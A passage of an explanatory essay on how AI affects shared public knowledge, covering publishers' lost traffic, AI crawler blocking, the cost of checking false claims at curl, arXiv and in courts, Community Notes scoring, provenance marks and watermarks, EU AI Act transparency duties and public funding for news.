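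Commercial publishers have lost visits too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next, which found that the typical premium publisher got 10 percent fewer visits from Google searches over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so other changes at Google may have caused part of the loss.

Some sources may even gain from AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe another 2026 study, which found that Reddit communities exposed to AI summaries got more comments from more people. Google's summaries often link to Reddit, including for searches where the site would otherwise rank low.

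### Whether newsrooms have shrunk

The town needs its newspaper to keep sending someone to the laboratory even if fewer people visit the paper's site. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no sign that publishers cut back on reporting in the first years after ChatGPT's release. Editors and other content producers made up a growing share of publishers' job advertisements. Publishers added interactive features and advertising technology to their pages rather than producing more text, perhaps because an AI summary can't easily reproduce an interactive map.

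This is encouraging, but it isn't a strong test. Most of the data come from before May 2024, when visits from search were still fairly steady. The editorial share of job advertisements can also rise because a publisher stops hiring salespeople, and advertisements don't record dismissals or closures.

The effect could also be too small to notice so far. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model, a 10 percent loss of reading time reduces the supply of true reports by about 7 percent, equivalent to about two jobs in a newsroom of 30 people.

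### What AI companies pay

AI companies also pay people who write. Williams estimates the total in the low billions of dollars and attributes most of it to one legal settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion over its use of books. That payment compensates for past copying, so it does little to fund future reporting.

Licences are more promising because an AI company that wants fresh material has to keep paying for it. OpenAI has a partnership with Stack Overflow, and Google has a data agreement with Reddit. The Wikimedia Foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026).

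But a licence pays the site's owner, and on Stack Overflow and Reddit unpaid users write the answers. Noroozian and colleagues add that many shared collections have no single owner to receive the money. A local newspaper has an owner but little bargaining power, because few people would cancel an AI subscription if the AI couldn't answer questions about one town's water.

### Sites that turn AI crawlers away

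A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally honour these requests. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) checked about 4,000 sites rated by the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check for these files. Among sites that had one, 60 percent of reputable news sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the whole site, up from 23 percent in September 2023. The share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 5 to 9 percent over the same period.

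An AI company that used only sites that bar no AI crawlers would keep 42 percent of the working reputable sites and 93 percent of the misinformation sites, more than doubling the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable ones in its collection. In practice the shift would be smaller, because many sites bar some crawlers and admit others.

The bans affect current answers as well as training. By May 2025, 45 percent of the reputable sites had barred the program that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question.

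The contrast is much weaker in how many sites actually refuse to serve a crawler. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's main crawler, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused. They didn't examine what AI models are trained on. Developers filter their training data and buy licences, and the sources that assistants cite are still mostly credible, so the bans alone don't show that assistants draw on worse material.

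Blocking may also hurt the publisher. About three quarters of the top publishers that Zhao and Berman studied blocked AI crawlers, and their visits fell by about 7 percent in the following six weeks relative to publishers that hadn't. A smaller panel of human readers showed a similar but less certain fall, so the missing visitors may not all have been bots. Some publishers stopped blocking in 2024. Chatbots sent publishers few readers in those years, so it is puzzling that blocking would reduce visits so much so quickly. The explanation may be that publishers that expected to lose readers were quicker to block.

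If blocking AI crawlers does reduce visits to publishers' sites, publishers also face a free-rider problem. They could demand better payment from AI companies if they all blocked the crawlers, but each would do better by letting the crawlers in while its rivals blocked them.

### Open pages become club goods

A page that bars AI crawlers is still free to anyone who visits it, but an AI advisor that respects the ban can't read it. A paywall shuts out both the advisor and readers who don't pay. Either way, good information becomes less like a public good and more like a club good, and people with free advisors and no subscriptions are left with what remains. A household that pays for a newspaper can still read about the well, but its neighbours' advisors may find only the forged document, and the neighbours' votes affect the household too.

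Williams compares this to the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. On this view, AI companies turn a shared resource into private wealth and weaken the communities that maintain it. Williams acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Villagers lost the fenced fields, but an encyclopedia's articles remain available after a model has trained on them. The shared resource gets worse only if contributors stop or owners restrict access. Noroozian and colleagues point out that crude restrictions also keep out libraries and researchers who collect pages for the public good.

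Licensing could reverse much of this. If an AI company pays a newspaper for its reports and uses them to answer everyone's questions, people can learn what the newspaper found without subscribing. This would depend on the AI company continuing to offer a free service and to buy good sources for it.

AI also makes it easier to add to public knowledge. Noroozian and colleagues expect it to help translate and catalogue public collections. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but Pew ranks its Wikipedia only 25th in all-time page views. Good translation could give hundreds of millions of people more to read, though someone would still have to check it.

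### Which predictions researchers have tested

The evidence so far seems to support the first steps of the formal models. AI answers divert visits from sources, as assumed by Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet and by Chan, although the measured loss at Wikipedia is modest. Private answers also reduce public contributions, as in the model by Acemoglu and his co-authors, and the reduction is largest where the AI has the most material to draw on.

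The later steps remain untested. Nobody has shown that lost visits lead to fewer true reports, or that any community's general knowledge has declined. A drop in new posts slows the growth of an archive, but post counts don't measure whether old answers are going out of date faster than new ones arrive. The tipping points in both models are still theoretical.

More data may not settle these questions, because researchers are running out of comparison groups that AI has not affected. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison in May 2023 because capable models were spreading in Russia and China and getting better at mathematics. Google began introducing AI summaries in the European Union in early 2025, so the EU is no longer a clean comparison for studying their effects.

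## The cost of making false claims and the cost of checking them

Even if people keep adding to public knowledge, somebody has to check what they add, and checkers are short of time. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, who had just watched a political talk show, wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this Brandolini's law. It is an adage rather than a measurement, but it implies something testable. If a false claim costs $m$ to make and $c$ to refute, $c/m$ should be at least 10. (The parameter $\theta$ in the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model is a different ratio, between the cost of a lie and the cost of a true report.)

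Few estimates include both costs. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, quoted one in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). It comes from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws. Assessing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time. Each claim therefore cost about 9 cents to make and would cost about $36 to assess, roughly 400 times as much. The half hour is an assumption, and some of the flaws were presumably real, so the $36 is the cost of sorting true claims from false ones rather than of refuting false ones. But a checker who doesn't know in advance which claims are false has to pay that cost for every claim.

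### Why an honest group can't answer in kind

This asymmetry limits strategy-stealing. Suppose the forgers and their opponents in the town each have $1,000 and can write a claim for 1 cent. The forgers can publish 100,000 claims. If the opponents publish only what they have verified, at $5 a claim, they can publish about 200. If AI cuts the cost of verifying a claim to 5 cents, they can publish about 16,700, still only a sixth as many as the forgers.

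AIs that made more claims tended to be more persuasive in the experiments described earlier, so the number of claims probably matters, especially under a deadline. Debaters call making more points than an opponent has time to answer a "Gish gallop", a name the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined in 1994 after the creationist Duane Gish. The town votes in a month, and a correction that arrives after the vote is useless. Slow Community Notes on X raise the same concern.

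The opponents could keep up by giving up verification, but then both sides would be spreading unchecked claims and the town would have nobody worth believing. They would do better to check the documents that many claims rely on than to answer every claim. If they can show that the second water document has a forged signature, they don't have to rebut everything that relies on it. Christiano's point about majorities applies here too, since people who can't copy a strategy may still be able to stop it.

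### Bug reports at curl

The curl project is the clearest example of how claims that take little effort to make affect the people who check them. Stenberg estimates that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Like many software projects, it used to pay bounties of $500 to $10,000 for reports of security flaws. In September 2025 its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week, and each took from hours to several days to assess, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

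One report from May 2025 described an attack in convincing detail, but it blamed a function that didn't exist in curl and included fake output from a debugging tool. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts Stenberg's estimate that one report in six used to reveal a real flaw, but only one in 20 or 30 did by early 2026. If every report takes equally long to assess, the team was spending three to five times as long on reports for each real flaw. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying bounties.

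Within weeks the false reports had nearly disappeared. By April 2026, 15 to 16 percent of reports again described real flaws, and reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025 (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 describes a stretch that month with about ten new reports a day.

In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a single email claiming 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining claim would have created the flaw it described.

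Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but they still strained the team, which had not dealt with 11 of them about two weeks later. Stenberg says that better reports take longer to assess and that AI too readily labels bugs as vulnerabilities. Brandolini's law is about falsehoods, but curl had more difficulty handling a large number of mostly accurate claims.

Other projects still complain of false reports. Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products on 1 October 2026, blaming a rise in automated submissions that were mostly invalid, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for companies, more than quadrupled in three weeks of March, and that most were false or of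 low quality. heise online's *Due to AI* says that the software company Nextcloud suspended payments for bug reports and now accepts only those that the sender has verified by hand. But HackerOne, another bounty platform, said the share of real flaws held steady at about 25 percent while submissions rose 76 percent in a year, according to AI Directory's *ai generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*.

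Money may explain part of the difference, because Google was still paying for reports and curl had stopped. Better AI models probably also contributed to curl's improvement, since Stenberg saw little change in the first days after the bounty ended.

A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 if it proves real, which resembles the deposit Christiano wanted from strangers who send him messages. Someone who is right 5 percent of the time would lose $9 per report on average. But someone who is right 15 percent of the time, about the normal rate at curl, would lose $7, so the fee would drive away useful reporters too. A $100 reward would work better, because reporters would break even if they were right 10 percent of the time, and only the careless ones would lose money.

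### Archives, encyclopedias and courts

At arXiv, a public archive where scientists post papers before peer review, monthly submissions took eight years to double, from about 9,900 in September 2016 to 20,600 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Since October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing.

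The archive also suspends authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check an AI's output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Moderators can find such evidence without judging the science, so the rule takes fairly little work to apply to any one paper. Research integrity experts doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The archive's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI improves and submitters adapt.

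Peer-reviewed journals have a similar problem. Williams cites an estimate that they published more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025 alone.

Williams also reports that Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with AI. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition can delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it contains signs that nobody reviewed the AI's text. These signs include invented references and remarks that a chatbot addressed to its user. Checking for such carelessness takes less time than checking whether the article is true, but it will miss false articles that a forger has proofread.

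Judges can't discard a filing just because they suspect it. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented content held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Law360 Canada found 7 Canadian decisions from 2024 that flagged invented cases, 80 from 2025, and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Some of this increase may come from judges checking more carefully.

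Courts can, however, penalize careless filers. American Legal Blogger puts US penalties for such filings at more than $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026. A new court rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. This works because courts know who filed a document, whereas the town doesn't know who wrote the second water report.

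### Checking gets cheaper too

AI has also made claims easier to check. X users sent Grok and Perplexity an average of roughly 7,000 fact-check requests a day over several months of 2025. Professional fact-checkers could never have investigated that number, although many requests presumably concerned the same claims.

Invented citations are now among the easiest errors to catch. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker and describes it in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Tay, a university librarian, finds that research tools almost never invent a citation if they verify each one with ordinary code. These tools still cite real papers for claims the papers don't support, and a person or an AI has to read the paper to catch that.

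Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that someone reporting a suspected software bug can get AI, with "a prompt or two", to write a small program that triggers it. Writing one used to be a difficult part of reporting a bug. A maintainer can run the program to see whether the bug exists, but still has to judge whether it puts anyone at risk.

Mathematical claims are the easiest to verify when they come with a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program checks every step, so readers don't need to trust the author or follow the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the headline.

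Most false claims need no answer because hardly anyone sees them. But curl, arXiv and the courts have to deal with whatever people send them. Stenberg points out that ignoring AI-written reports would leave real flaws unfixed. These three cases therefore probably overstate the burden on ordinary readers, who can ignore most of what people publish.

### A million false claims

Suppose forgers publish a million false claims at 1 cent each, for a total of $10,000, and one claim in a thousand gets any attention. That leaves 1,000 claims to check.

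| Who checks the 1,000 claims | Cost of one check | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One human fact-checking service | $5 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 private AI advisors, each on its own | 5 cents | $50,000 |
| One AI system that shares its results | 5 cents | $50 |

With human checkers, each refutation costs 500 times as much as the claim, as Brandolini's law would lead one to expect. Yet the defenders spend only half as much as the forgers. With private advisors, each check costs a hundredth as much, but the total is ten times higher, because 1,000 advisors do the same work. In general, if a share $s$ of the claims gets attention and $k$ checkers work separately, the defenders' spending divided by the forgers' is

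$$\frac{s\,k\,c}{m}.$$

AI lowers $c$, the cost of making a false claim, and sharing lowers $k$, the cost of checking one. The share $s$ may be larger for advisors than for people, because an advisor can retrieve a page that no person ever visits.

The result of a check is non-rival, so producing it 1,000 times is wasteful, but sharing it brings back the free-rider problem. At human prices, 1,000 households could split the $5,000 bill for $5 each, but probably none would pay it alone. At AI prices the checks cost $50 in total, the same as each household was already spending on its own advisor's checks. One household could share its results with the town at almost no extra cost, even if nobody else contributed. Cheap AI therefore removes much of the free-rider problem for claims that it can settle.

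Companies that sell advisors can also avoid some duplication by checking a claim once and reusing the verdict for all their customers. The check is then a club good, and different companies still repeat each other's work. Some repetition is worth paying for, because a single shared checker would pass its mistakes on to everyone. But three independent checks of every claim would cost $150 in total, or 0.3% of $50,000.

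Since 26 October 2026, curl's maintainers have handled reports of minor security flaws in public so that anyone can help check them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes that more people will share it. But attackers can also read about the flaws before the project fixes them. Free-riding is a problem here too. Many companies build curl into their products, and Stenberg would like more of them to help fund the project but doesn't expect much to change.

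### Claims that nobody can settle from a desk

A price of 5 cents is plausible only for claims that someone can settle by inspecting documents.

| What settles the claim | Example from the town | What a household with an AI advisor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The second document cites a real regulation | Nothing |
| Access | The laboratory mishandled its samples | The laboratory's internal records |
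| Fieldwork | The well contains no arsenic today | A fresh sample and a test |
| Time | The treatment plant will reduce illness | Years of health data |

As inspection gets easier, forgers have more reason to choose claims that take access, fieldwork or time to check. The second water document's main claim is already of this kind. It is about what happened inside the laboratory, so an advisor could find every sentence plausible and still have no way to test that claim.

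A good advisor does not reduce the cost of fieldwork. If a test of the well costs $150, as in the example of the two households, the forgers can wait for the result and then spend 1 cent to claim that it is out of date. Refuting that claim takes another $150 test, which costs 15,000 times as much as the claim. Sharing results saves the most money for fieldwork, since 1,000 households that each tested the well would spend $150,000 to learn the same thing.

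Access to the records is often unavailable even to people willing to pay for it. The laboratory has good reasons not to open its records to strangers, including other clients' privacy, and it could hardly handle separate visits from 1,000 suspicious households. A court or regulator can demand the records and publish what they show, but the finding will settle the dispute only for residents who trust whoever examined the records.

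## Trials of shared protection: notes, provenance marks and public funding

Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, is meant to settle disputes without an authority that everyone trusts. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. If raters who usually disagree with each other find a note helpful, X shows it to everyone who sees the post.

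### How a note gets its score

In the version that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe, a rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not. The model predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and $i_u$ measures how lenient this rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints with zero in the middle, so their product is positive if both are on the same side. The note's score is $i_n$, the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

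The model uses no data on anyone's politics. Fitting adjusts all the numbers until the predictions match the ratings, and people who tend to like the same notes end up on the same side. It also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ as for the viewpoints, so the model attributes agreement to shared viewpoints where possible. The system then drops raters who too often disagreed with the provisional results and fits the model again. A note appears if it has at least five ratings and a score of at least 0.40.

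Suppose the model places opponents of the town's treatment plant at +1 and supporters at −1, all raters are equally lenient, and $\mu$ is 0.3. Two notes about the second water document each get ten ratings, eight of them "helpful". A note's score is then roughly the midpoint between the two groups' average ratings, minus $\mu$. The penalty pulls the score slightly towards zero.

| Note | Opponents who found it helpful | Supporters who found it helpful | Score | Shown? |
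|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The document's reference number doesn't exist" | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.49 | Yes |
| "The council wants your money" | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.20 | No |

A simple vote would treat the notes alike. A score based on few ratings can also be fragile. If one more person had rated the first note unhelpful, its score would have been 0.39 and nobody outside the programme would have seen it.

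### Good notes that arrive late or never

Notes reduce engagement among people who see them. In Twitter's own randomised test, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a post with a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared those that received a note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. A note cut later reposts by 46.1 percent but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6 percent, which implies that about three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

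Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a different method and estimated that notes reduced spread by 62 percent. They also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. However, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites evidence that notes increase anger in replies by 13 percent.

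For the town's vote, coverage is a bigger problem than delay. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters reached agreement on only 11.5 percent of 1.8 million notes. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear, and a post about one town's well may not reach ten active raters.

Notes can also fail because the subject divides people. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers answered it quickly, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but none won enough support from raters. If the treatment plant became a partisan issue, an accurate note about the arsenic could fail in the same way.

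### AI writers and human raters

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, but only people rate them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field trial that compared 1,614 AI-written notes with human notes on the same posts. Centrist raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank towards the political extremes, especially on the right. Even so, X showed 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones, partly because the AI had to wait for users to flag a post and its notes therefore received fewer ratings.

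AI has since greatly increased the supply of notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X now shows 86 percent more notes a day than before AI writers joined. Raters' time is now the scarce resource. AI notes use it more efficiently. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports 304 ratings for each AI note that X showed and 908 for each human one. But about 88 percent of all notes still lack enough ratings for a verdict.

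In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that volunteers' suggestions made AI-drafted notes more helpful. But X showed these joint notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

Reusing notes would save raters' time. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, found that 140 of 340 claims with notes on X also appeared on Bluesky, in 916 posts. For almost half of those posts, a suitable note already existed when the post went up. Their automated system found 70 percent of the known matches, but about 27 percent of the matches it proposed were wrong, so someone would still have to check them.

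### Signed metadata and watermarks

Unlike notes, which people add after publication, provenance marks accompany content from the start. In the main industry standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program records how it made a file and computes a short fingerprint of the contents. It signs both with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the contents, they no longer match the fingerprint.

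The signature shows who vouched for a file, but not whether the scene was staged or the caption is true. A screenshot or a platform's compression can also strip it out. A missing signature therefore proves very little, at least while most genuine files don't have one.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives some copying. A text watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves at each step. The model slightly favours green words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be green, and the chance of getting 140 or more is less than one in ten million. Rewriting the text with another model can remove the pattern, and someone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out.

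Platforms have often failed to use the marks they receive. In a 2025 audit, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30 percent. That year, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with C2PA data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it did so in the video's description.

Labelling only some fakes can make the unlabelled ones more convincing. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 30 percent of those. Then 41 percent of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-made, but a reader may take the missing label as a sign that they are real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues measured a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-check warnings in 2020. Without any warnings, people would consider sharing 30 percent of false headlines. When some false headlines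 carried warnings, people would consider sharing 16 percent of those and 36 percent of the false headlines without warnings.

Labels that read only "AI-generated" have another drawback, since they don't indicate whether the content is accurate. In an experiment with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that this label made people less willing to believe a headline, even when it was true or written by a person. An accurate AI summary of the laboratory report could lose readers' trust because of an honest label. Labels that identify a trusted source, such as the laboratory's own signature, seem more useful to the town.

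### The EU's transparency duties

The European Union now requires many of these marks. Most duties in Article 50 of its AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July changed some dates, but it did not change the substance of these duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

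| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of new generative systems | Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-made | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of generative systems already on sale by then | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write published text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered it | 2 August 2026 |

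Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that nobody has to retroactively label material made before 2 August 2026. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, points out that the disclosure duty for text doesn't apply if a person reviewed the text before publication. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

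It is too early to measure the law's effect, since the last of these deadlines passed only this week. The law will probably mainly improve labelling by large companies, which regulators can identify and fine. The forgers in the town can use an open model without a watermark and publish anonymously. If nearly all lawful AI content carried a label, their unlabelled document might look more trustworthy.

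### Public money for news and archives

Public funding can supply new reporting, which labels and notes can't. Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2013) surveyed viewers in six countries and found that people who watched public broadcasters knew more about current affairs than similar people who watched commercial news. The benefit varied, and seemed to depend on the broadcaster's independence, share of public funding and audience size. People who choose public television may also differ from other viewers in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

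Residents benefit from a local newspaper even if they never read it. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy (2020) found that American local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a newspaper closed, probably because nobody was watching how officials spent the money. If the town borrowed $20 million for its treatment plant, the higher rate would add $10,000 to $22,000 a year in interest, which non-subscribers would help pay. This finding supports funding reporters, but doesn't show that subsidised reporters do the same job.

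In Britain, the BBC has since 2018 paid for about 165 reporters who work for local news companies and cover councils. Other news organisations in the scheme can use their stories. In the town, a reporter like this could attend council meetings and ask for the sampling records even if the local paper had lost its advertising.

The causal evidence for open archives is stronger. Before the internet, Americans who wanted to read patents usually had to visit one of a few special libraries. Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger found that when a new patent library opened, local inventors produced 8 to 20 percent more patents than those near comparable libraries without the collection. The patents were already legally public, so the gain came from making them easier to consult. Putting the waterworks' sampling records online might help for the same reason.

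### Whether better tracking would make honesty pay

In December 2025 Forethought sketched five AI tools for what it calls "collective epistemics". Community notes for everything would add context to pages anywhere on the web. Rhetoric highlighting would flag misleading wording and citations that don't support the text. Reliability tracking would score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises. Tests of "epistemic virtue" would check AI systems for bias and flattery, for example by swapping the company named in a question to see whether the answer changes. Provenance tracing would follow a claim through its citations to the original evidence.

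Forethought considers all of this feasible. Its cost estimates support sharing the work, as they do for checking claims. A good AI note might cost 1 to 10 cents per post, while highlighting the rhetoric in an hour's reading might cost from about $1 to hundreds of dollars.

The larger hope is that people will lie less if others can easily see their record. Suppose an official gains 10 units from a false statement and loses 50 if caught, because lying is rare and shocking. The official then benefits from lying only if the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent. Where everybody lies, the official might lose only 15 if caught, and so would benefit from lying unless the chance exceeds 67 percent. A tool that raised the chance from 10 to 40 percent would therefore deter lying only in the first case. This fits Forethought's view that a society can settle into either high or low honesty, and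 it suggests that such tools work best before standards have collapsed.

This argument is promising, but nobody has tested it at scale. It applies to officials and newspapers, who have reputations to protect, but hardly to anonymous forgers. Unreliable people would also have strong reason to attack the ratings or build rival ones. As with its personal tools, Forethought expects few people to seek out the ratings, so it suggests building them into platforms and browsers. That would give platform owners considerable power over the ratings.

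### When the best-protected people leave

Private protection may also weaken the political pressure for shared protection. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to a declining service by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and the railway could survive without their money.

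The sociologist Andrew Szasz applied a similar idea to pollution in *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007). He uses the term "inverted quarantine" for people's attempts to separate themselves from an unhealthy environment by buying things such as bottled water, because an ordinary quarantine separates sick people from a healthy community. These people feel safer than they are, so they put less pressure on governments to clean up the environment.

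The evidence for this is suggestive. In *The Profits of Distrust* (2022), Manuel Teodoro, Samantha Zuhlke and David Switzer link drinking bottled water in the United States to lower political participation. But distrust of government could cause both, in which case reducing bottled water consumption wouldn't increase participation.

The evidence from schools is mixed. After Chile introduced nationwide school vouchers in 1981, many of the better students left public schools, and Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola (2006) found no sign that average results improved. In Florida, however, David Figlio, Cassandra Hart and Krzysztof Karbownik found that as a private-school scholarship programme grew, students who stayed in public schools did better where there was more competition. Exit can evidently push a public service to improve if the people running it notice the loss and can respond.

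Private buyers can also pay for tools that later protect everyone. In the early 1980s, airbags were an expensive option on luxury Mercedes cars. Manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and by the late 1990s American law required them in all new cars. AI advisors could spread the same way, although airbags reached the last buyers only because of a law.

A household with a perfect advisor has less reason to stop pressing for shared protection than one with a good water filter, because the advisor can warn it that the town is about to vote the wrong way. Szasz's worry applies more to a household that thinks good information at home is all it needs. If the best-informed families also send their children to a private school with its own water supply, the council may lose the people most able to explain the laboratory report on the town's water.

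### Who controls the shared system

Shared protection gives someone power over what everyone sees. X created Community Notes partly so that the company wouldn't decide what was misleading. But in September 2026, six AI accounts run by X wrote 55 percent of the notes it showed, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Human raters still had to approve these notes, but X could influence which posts got a correction and how the correction was worded.

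Outsiders can also try to manipulate the ratings. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down good notes, the system stopped showing any good notes, because there were enough saboteurs to shift the consensus used to detect them. Real saboteurs would first have to get that many accounts into the programme, and X requires a verified phone number and six months of history. Anyone who succeeded, though, could suppress accurate corrections without deleting any posts.

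Central systems also fail all at once. Facebook and TikTok adopted the same core algorithm as X, so they may share its weaknesses. Public funding has a similar problem when it comes from one source. In July 2025, the US Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting. Funding from several sources with long commitments would be harder to cut off or control.

Publishing the code and data helps too. DiResta and others could work out who ran the six accounts because X had released both, whereas Truong and colleagues couldn't examine Meta's or TikTok's systems in the same way. Bluesky goes further and lets users choose between labelling services run by independent groups. Arora and colleagues built their system as one of these services. If a labeller became corrupt, users could switch to another, but people who chose different labellers would no longer see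 the same corrections.
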